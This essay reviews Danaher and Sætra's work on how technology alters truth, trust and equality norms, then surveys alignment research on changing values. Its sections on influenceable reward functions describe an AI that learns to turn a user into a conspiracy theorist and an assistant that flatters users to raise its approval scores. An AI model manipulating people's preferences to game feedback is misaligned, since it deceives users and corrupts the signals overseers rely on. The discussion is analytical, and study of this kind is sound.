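In some small ways, machines are already replacing trust in other people. A visitor to a foreign city once had to ask a stranger for directions but can now follow a phone, which is faster and avoids an awkward conversation. Chess experts defer to computers, and patients may one day defer to robot surgeons. People have always known that human experts make mistakes, but nothing better used to be available. Danaher and Sætra worry that once machines surpass the best human experts at some tasks, people may come to distrust humans even at tasks where no machine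 does better.

Other machines could reduce people's need to trust one another. If software could detect lies, or if people merely believed it could, they would have less need to take anyone's word. Promoters of blockchains (shared digital ledgers that let strangers make payments without a bank) call them "trust-free". But users still depend on whoever owns and controls the system, so they may just be trusting technologists instead of bankers.

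Social robots could affect trust more deeply, because people learn whom to trust through a lifetime of dealing with others. If many of those dealings were with robots, and people thought trust didn't apply to robots, they might learn to manage without trust. People who realised a robot had deceived them might become suspicious of everyone, while others might go on trusting as before, or trust too much. Danaher and Sætra suggest that humans could evolve to be less trusting if the least trusting people did best. This is the most speculative idea in the paper, and it would require robots to influence, over a very long time, who has children.

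Robotomorphy, or seeing humans as robot-like, could have a similar effect. If people thought of each other as machines, they might ask only whether a colleague will perform as expected, the way they would with a car. In a talk summarised in Østfold University College's *How robots and AI tell a story*, Sætra added that people who model humanity on robots also make robots an ideal to live up to. Kim and McGill's experiments lend robotomorphy some support, but the consequence they reported was worse treatment of employees, not a loss of trust.

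### Can anyone trust a robot?

Danaher and Sætra disagree about whether people can trust machines. Danaher thinks you could trust a robot that talks with you, keeps its word and consistently acts as if it wants what is best for you. Sætra thinks you could only rely on such a robot.

Danaher's answer comes from ethical behaviourism, a theory he defended in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020). That paper is about moral status, meaning whether there are moral limits on how people may treat robots. Danaher argues that if a robot consistently behaves like a being that most people agree has moral status, such as an animal that feels pain, people should give the robot the same status. He accepts that consciousness may ultimately give a being its moral status, but nobody can observe another being's consciousness, so everyone has to infer it from behaviour. He thinks it would be wrong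 to demand more evidence from robots than from humans and animals. The same reasoning applied to trust implies that a robot that consistently acts benevolently is probably benevolent.

Sætra sees machines as instruments of the people who make and use them. In his view, a social robot is the same sort of thing as a garbage compressor, though much more complicated, and few people would call a garbage compressor benevolent just because it works. Benevolence and integrity require motives and a kind of autonomy that the robot only imitates.

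The dispute affects what counts as a loss of trust. Suppose a lonely man starts confiding in a robot instead of a neighbour. If Danaher is right, the man may just have moved his trust, and society need not have any less of it. If Sætra is right, the man has replaced trust with reliance. And if he believes the robot cares about him, he is overtrusting it, however well it behaves.

Ethical behaviourism seems harder to defend for trust than for moral status. When we trust people, we expect them to treat us well even when doing so no longer benefits them, and their past behaviour may tell us little about that. A con artist can be charming for months before taking the money, and a company that sells companion robots has an obvious reason to make them seem caring. Danaher could reply that humans can deceive us too, and that the answer is to look at more of their behaviour. His definition of behaviour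 is broad enough to include brain activity, so it would presumably include what engineers can observe inside a robot. But then a friendly manner is no longer enough to earn trust, and the theory moves closer to its critics' position.

*Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), a critique of the theory, makes a related point about moral status. It treats the strongest version of ethical behaviourism as an inference to the best explanation of a robot's behaviour. The best explanation can then depend on what the robot is made of and how it differs from a living thing. The same reasoning applies to trust. A robot designed to sound caring will sound that way whether or not it cares, so its tone is weak evidence that it does.

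### Four patterns, and how to test them

Danaher and Sætra find four patterns that truth and trust share:

| Pattern | Truth | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Changed cost | Truth is costlier to find, and like-minded people are easier to find | Machines give help and information more cheaply than people do |
| Substitution | People settle for comfort or group loyalty | People settle for reliance on machines |
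| Perceived scarcity | Truth seems more precious to those who still seek it | Trusting a person shows more respect when a machine was available |
| New gatekeepers | People who can detect fakes gain power | Technologists take power from banks, professionals and other experts |

The effects on truth and trust can also block each other. If people see machines as sources of disinformation, they may refuse to rely on them in place of humans. Danaher and Sætra suggest that someone might trust a chess AI but not an AI presented as an expert on political policy. If people instead decide that machines are the best route to the truth, truth could keep its value while trust in humans declines.

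This suggests that people will come to rely on machines soonest where they can easily check the results, as with maps and chess. Danaher and Sætra don't make this testable prediction, since they aim to describe plausible scenarios.

As it stands, the theory is hard to refute because it can explain people coming to care either less or more about truth. Danaher and Sætra expect truth's instrumental value to fall, but they also expect scarcity to raise its intrinsic value. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to predict which people will react in which way and measure the two kinds of value separately. For example, they could ask people whether they would want to know an unpleasant truth that they could do nothing about, and ask the same people again some years later.

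A change in behaviour is also easy to mistake for a change in values. A tourist who follows her phone instead of asking strangers for directions may value trust between strangers as much as her grandparents did. Similarly, if surveys find that people trust AI, the news or each other less, people might value trust less, or they might value it as much as ever but think it is less often deserved. Experiments on deepfakes can measure how often people believe fake videos or doubt real ones, but someone who is easily fooled may still care a great deal about the truth.

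Danaher and Sætra's most relevant evidence is a series of studies by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2022), who found that people feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does. Danaher and Sætra link this to a belief that algorithms are unbiased. Outrage is a moral emotion, so these studies come closer to measuring morality than a count of map users would. But they are about how people judge algorithms, and people could be lenient towards algorithms without valuing trust in humans any less.

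### Equality of opportunity

Danaher took a similar approach to equality in *Generative AI and the Future of Equality Norms* (2024). Equality of outcome means everyone gets a roughly equal share of goods such as wealth and housing. Equality of opportunity means everyone has a roughly equal chance to compete for things such as jobs and education, and most liberal societies give it priority. Danaher argues that cognitive ability, whether real or perceived, helps determine who succeeds in a modern economy, and that generative AI seems to most help people who have less of this ability. He calls this an "inverse skills bias".

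If AI helps less skilled workers catch up, equality of opportunity becomes easier to achieve and may become more popular. But as Danaher points out in *Why Values are Always Apt for Technological Disruption*, AI might later take the jobs that people were competing for. Societies might then look for other kinds of opportunity to share out, turn to equality of outcome, or come to care less about equality altogether.

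Recent evidence gives the first step a good deal of support. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and reply to an email from their boss. Some, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. The more educated participants outscored the less educated by 0.548 standard deviations without the assistant but by only 0.139 with it, so AI closed about three quarters of the gap. Everyone then answered further questions without the assistant. Less educated people who had used AI did slightly better on these than those who had not, but still trailed more educated users by 0.200 standard deviations. Some of the levelling therefore disappeared once the assistant was removed. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, which is well behind current models, and a stronger one might close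 more of the gap or reward different skills.

The bias doesn't appear everywhere. Cruces and colleagues describe a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which AI raised the output of novice or lower-skilled agents by 30–34% and made little difference to the most experienced. But they also describe a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones, and an experiment in Kenya in which AI advice helped strong entrepreneurs and harmed weak ones. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) suggests this is because AI gives an advantage to people who are good at directing it and checking its output. In that study, training and guidance reduced the differences between users without lowering average performance.

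AI could also improve someone's work while damaging their reputation. Dupree and Liang (2026), in *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use*, propose that people from marginalised groups may turn to AI because they fear being stereotyped, and that colleagues who suspect they used AI may then judge them as less capable or less credible.

There is less agreement about whether AI is taking the jobs. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement in American payroll records, but the gap for young workers in highly exposed occupations had grown to 19%. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by 10% in the least exposed (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81, a gap of 19%). The decline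 occurred only where employers use AI to automate work. In the full study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) gives a good reason for that caution. Using public American data, Meng and Chen found that young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% relative to other industries and older workers. But they found relative declines of 15–18% in the same industries around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those earlier periods, whereas recently they have not. Meng and Chen conclude that they can't attribute the decline to AI from their data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*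 (2026) cites Danish and American studies that found no effect on total employment, but also a British one in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially of junior staff.

In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, the economist Guy Lichtinger explains how AI could help junior workers and threaten their jobs at the same time. Experiments usually give everyone the same task, but he points out that in real firms a junior analyst cleans the data and a senior one interprets the results. AI may make the junior analyst better at cleaning data while reducing the firm's need for junior analysts. Danaher expects AI to make competition more equal first and remove the jobs later, but a graduate looking for work in 2026 may face both at once, without first seeing AI make opportunities more equal.

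These studies all measure output, employment or hiring, so they test Danaher's premises but not his conclusion about equality norms. To test that conclusion, researchers would have to ask workers over several years what they think a fair chance is and whether they would prefer more equal outcomes. They would also have to separate changed values from self-interest, because someone who has just lost a job may support redistribution without changing their mind about what equality means.

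## How should people and AI designers respond to changing values?

If earlier societies were wrong about slavery, people today are probably wrong about something too, and their descendants may condemn them for it. Philosophers call a radical change in a group's moral beliefs and practices a moral revolution. In *The normative significance of future moral revolutions*, Danaher and Hopster ask how the prospect of another one should affect people now. They find eight answers in recent philosophy and endorse none, because they aim to set out the options and show what each depends on.

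The answers depend partly on how certain people are about the future. Danaher calls this one of the paper's key insights in his blog post about it, *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions (New Paper)* (2022). The answers also differ in whether they concern action or belief, and in what they assume about ethics and the nature of moral claims.

Eating meat is a good example, though not one Danaher and Hopster are committed to. Suppose a man who eats factory-farmed meat expects his grandchildren to condemn it. If he is nearly certain of this, and thinks they will understand animals better than he does, he has a reason to stop now. If he thinks opinion could go either way, he might just avoid commitments that are hard to reverse, such as putting his savings into a factory farm. He could also keep eating meat but become less confident that it is permissible. And if he thinks moral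 claims are true only relative to a society, his grandchildren's judgment may have no authority over him.

A forecast that moral values will change is not by itself a reason to adopt the new values. Someone who learns that most people will stop caring about privacy by 2050 might reasonably decide to defend it more strongly.

Individuals can leave such questions open for years, but an AI system has to act on some set of values in the meantime. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values, and changing values create at least three problems for it. AI researchers, not Danaher, developed most of the arguments about these problems.

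### Whose values, and from what date?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Obeying her would respect her present wishes but override her earlier instruction, which she gave for exactly this situation.

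Standard alignment methods avoid the question by modelling a person's preferences as one fixed reward function, which scores everything the AI might do. Carroll and colleagues let the score depend on the person's state of mind as well. Write R(θ, s, a) for the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to action a in situation s. A designer could then add up the scores in several ways:

- by the original preferences: R(θ₀, s₀, a₀) + R(θ₀, s₁, a₁) + R(θ₀, s₂, a₂) + …
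- by the preferences held at each moment: R(θ₀, s₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, s₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, s₂, a₂) + …
- by the final preferences, so that the person judges everything in hindsight.

An AI that follows people's original preferences can trap them in those preferences. If a therapy chatbot learns what a patient wants while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought, it may go on encouraging those habits. Judging an AI's actions by people's current or final preferences avoids this problem, but gives the AI a reason to change people so that they become easier to please.

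Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives (unrelated to Danaher and Hopster's eight answers) and conclude that each either risks harmful influence or is too cautious. One of the most cautious allows the AI to act only if the person, in every state of mind they could end up in, would rate the result at least as highly as having no AI. Present and past Alice disagree about the fast food, so the assistant might never be able to help her with dinner.

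A designer also has to know that a preference really changed before choosing between the old one and the new one. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6–20% of the time, and did so more often when the choice was hard.

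Even without an AI talking to them between sessions, some participants seemed to consider fewer factors as the sessions went on, while others were just inconsistent. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but a record of people's choices isn't enough to tell the two apart.

### How can an AI be judged by values it has changed?

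In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the AI loses 100 points for the first one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives the AI 100 points for each one after that. If the AI maximises the sum of the points Bob gives at the time, its score is positive from the third step (−100 + 100 + 100 = 100), so it learns to convert him.

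That seems clearly wrong, but the mathematics doesn't capture what is wrong with it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Someone who resented the first of these conversations and was later grateful for it would have the same pattern of scores as Bob. Carroll and colleagues make the same general point, that a different story behind the same numbers can make the AI's influence look desirable.

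An invented example shows how much approval scores leave out. Suppose an assistant gives 100 people feedback on their work. At first, 60 prefer honest feedback and 40 prefer comforting feedback. After two years, only 40 prefer honest feedback. For simplicity, assume that 20 people switched to comfort and nobody switched the other way. (Random inconsistency would be an unlikely explanation, since it should push people in both directions.)

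Now suppose that these 20 people spend a month away from the assistant, read through its old feedback and think about what they want. Five endorse their new preference, and 15 decide that they would rather have honesty after all, even though they know they won't enjoy it. If people approve of feedback whenever it is the kind they currently enjoy, the assistant's options look like this:

| Preference the assistant follows | Get honest feedback | Get comforting feedback | Approve in the moment |
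|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Current | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Endorsed on reflection | 55 | 45 | 85 |

Following current preferences gets much higher approval, but the 20 people could have switched for two very different reasons. They might have learned from experience that harsh criticism makes them abandon projects and that they do better work when encouraged. Or the assistant might have flattered them until they could no longer stand criticism. Approval is 100 in both cases, so we can't tell from the scores whether people learned or were manipulated.

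The manipulation can also raise the assistant's approval rating. Criticism stings even when people ask for it, so suppose that honest feedback pleases those who want it 70% of the time, while comforting feedback pleases those who want it 95% of the time. When 60% of users want honest feedback and 40% want comfort, average approval is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 95 = 80%. After the switch, those shares are reversed and approval is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 95 = 85%. The assistant has gained five percentage points without giving better feedback, and its users have traded truth for comfort, as Danaher and Sætra worry they might.

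A comparison group would help estimate the assistant's effect. If 100 similar people without the assistant went from 60 who preferred honesty to 55, the assistant probably accounts for about 15 of the 20 who switched. Carroll and colleagues similarly define influence relative to how people's preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing. But this measures the size of the influence, not whether it was bad, since a good writing teacher would also change students' preferences.

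I think the most promising test comes from *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022), which suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good. A change of values is then justified if new information or experience justifies the new belief. Investigators could ask the 20 people what they had learned, then check whether they finish more projects when the assistant encourages them. This wouldn't settle every case, since some people may want comfort for its own sake, but it examines the reasons for the change, which approval scores don't measure.

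Reflection is an imperfect test. Someone whom an AI has thoroughly persuaded may endorse the persuasion, as Bob presumably would, and the result could depend on who asks the questions. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes reflective endorsement only one of several constraints on an AI, including a limit on how much it may influence people. The paper also acknowledges that someone must still decide which changes count as improvements.

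### Lock-in and drift

Value lock-in is the fixing of one set of values so firmly that later correction becomes very hard. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of how personal assistants might cause it. Each user has values V, the assistant has a picture M of those values, and E is the set of values that would serve the user best in current conditions. At every step:

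- the assistant updates M by a fraction λ of its distance from V;
- the assistant's influence pulls V back towards M by a fraction α of the distance between them;
- the user's own experience pulls V towards E by a fraction w of the distance between them.

The full model adds random variation and the influence of friends. Without these, the effect of the assistant is easy to work out. Suppose conditions change steadily, so that E moves a distance v at each step, and V and M have settled into moving at the same speed. M must then trail V by v/λ, so the assistant holds the user back by αv/λ per step. The user's experience has to make up for this as well as keeping pace with E, which means that V trails E by

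(v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

Without the assistant, the gap would be v/w. If α is 0.3 and λ is 0.1, the assistant makes it four times as large. The user may not notice, because in this model people use an assistant more when its picture of them is accurate, even if they and the assistant have both fallen far behind the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

Tomašev and colleagues favour more adaptive alignment, and an assistant that updates faster (a higher λ) does shrink the gap. But if w is close to zero, the gap is enormous however fast the assistant updates, because nothing is pulling the user towards E. The assistant then follows its users wherever they go, including towards values it has nudged them to adopt. Quick updating keeps the assistant from going out of date, but only people's own contact with the world protects them from drift. The model also assumes that a best set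 of values exists and that experience leads people towards it, and real designers don't know that either is true.

Lock-in can also affect a whole group. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model an AI that learns what its users believe and then advises them. The users treat its advice as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own opinions coming back to them. They become more confident, the AI learns from their confidence, and so on. If there are n users, the AI gives each one's opinion a weight p, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight q, the group is sure to miss the truth whenever

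n × p × q > 1.

For the 100 users in the feedback example, weights slightly above 0.1 would be enough. But people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so the condition may not hold for an AI with a hundred million users.

Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority" that knew only their own opinions. On all four topics, the simulated people ended up clustered near one extreme. However, they received no new evidence, which is the main thing that might have corrected them.

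The real-world evidence is mixed. In about 840,000 ChatGPT conversations, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of the three model updates that Qiu and colleagues could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary. Less variety is also far short of lock-in, and agreement is less clearly a mistake about values than about facts.

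### Design for value change

In *Design for value change* (2018), van de Poel observed that engineers who design with values in mind had paid little attention to how those values change once people use the technology. For example, engineers designed wind turbines mainly for sustainability, and residents' health became a design issue only after studies linked the noise to health problems. *Value Change and Technological Design* (van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) recommends anticipating such changes where possible, trying technologies on a small scale first, and monitoring values for as long as the product is in use.

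They also recommend designs that people can alter, designs with several uses, and "value robustness". This means choosing a design that is good enough under several sets of values over one that is ideal under today's. Suppose 100 people rate three styles of feedback. Those who prefer honesty give blunt feedback 10 out of 10 and comforting feedback 2, those who prefer comfort do the reverse, and everyone gives tactful honesty a 7. If 60 people prefer honesty, blunt feedback averages 6.8. If only 40 do, comforting feedback averages 6.8. Tactful honesty is nobody's favourite, but its average of 7 is the highest in both cases.

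This is sensible advice, and value robustness is especially useful for AI because a system that doesn't follow every shift in preferences has less incentive to cause one. But value robustness only works when a decent compromise exists. Adjustable designs are riskier. A thermostat doesn't change what temperature people like, but an assistant with a switch for "honest" and "comforting" may influence which one they choose.

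In Pondering AI's *Technical Morality with John Danaher*, Danaher says that laws such as the EU's AI Act mostly tell people what not to do. He would like designers to go through the six mechanisms of moral change, ask how their product might affect people's moral beliefs, and consider whether they want to encourage or resist those effects.

### Revising an AI's principles

Some developers write down the principles they want an AI to follow. *The Specification Trap* (2025) gives a good reason to revise these principles: AI changes the situations in which people apply them. For example, once millions of people write with AI, honesty may require them to say so, which a principle written earlier would not have mentioned. This resembles Danaher's point that people can keep a value while changing what they mean by it.

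But revision helps only if the people consulted are somewhat independent of the AI. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining a system on new preferences may not undo lock-in, because people it has already influenced may ask for more of the same. In the feedback example, a vote of current users would make comfort the default by 60 to 40. Developers could reduce this problem by also consulting people who don't use the assistant and keeping a record of what users wanted at the start.

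If an AI's values can be revised, people may lobby for the revisions they want. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that when developers ask people to describe their values in free text, people often answer with political slogans such as "Family Values", which may express loyalty to a group more than a considered view. Anyone with enough influence can put similar pressure on written principles.

Danaher contrasted Ireland's flexible constitution with the rigid American one when speaking to Vilaça and Karasinski. He was discussing societies, not AI, but the contrast is useful for thinking about how easy it should be to revise an AI's principles. If they were as hard to change as the American constitution, a mistake could last for generations. With principles as flexible as Ireland's constitution, an AI could follow a temporary majority that it had helped to create. A developer might make it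 easy to change how an assistant gives feedback and much harder to remove the limits on how it may influence people. The developer would still have to decide which other principles should be easy to change and which should be hard.

### Public deliberation and the anticipatory gap

Public deliberation could take some of these decisions away from developers. It might also uncover values that people's behaviour hides. Van de Poel describes research by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri on "pluralistic ignorance", in which people follow a norm they privately dislike because each thinks the others support it. In several countries, for instance, female genital cutting is more common than support for it. An AI that learned from behaviour would mistake such a norm for a shared value. Discussion might correct the error, provided people could first say in private what they think.

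Danaher thinks the European Union does comparatively well at involving the public, through regulators who are supposed to consult the groups a technology affects. He also tells Pondering AI that the EU has not obviously succeeded at data protection, and that critics blame its approach for holding back innovation. He thinks individual consent is not an easy substitute, because many people have become fatalistic about technology and agree to things without thinking about the harms.

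Timing makes all of this harder, because while a technology is new, people can still control it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it is much harder to control. Danaher calls this problem, which David Collingridge described in the early 1980s, the "anticipatory gap." He gives the example of smartphones, which schools could have restricted fairly easily in 2007, when few people saw a reason to. Now people see a reason, but parents depend on the phones too. Strict rules in 2007, however, might also have prevented some of the benefits.

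AI may widen the gap. In TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?*, van de Poel worries that companies are racing to release generative AI, leaving hardly any time to think about values, let alone how they change. Small trials would help with effects that appear quickly, but they could miss slower ones. A three-month trial of the feedback assistant might find that 59 people still preferred honesty, and by the time the number had fallen to 40, the assistant would have been on the market for nearly two years.

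*Constructive Alignment* proposes that safety requirements become stricter as a system gains more influence over people, which would at least direct attention to the right products. A translation app used on holiday could meet a low standard, while an assistant that remembers its users and talks to them every day would have to meet a much higher one. Regulators could apply this rule before knowing which values the assistant would change, because they would only need to know how long people use it, how much it remembers and how far it adapts to them.
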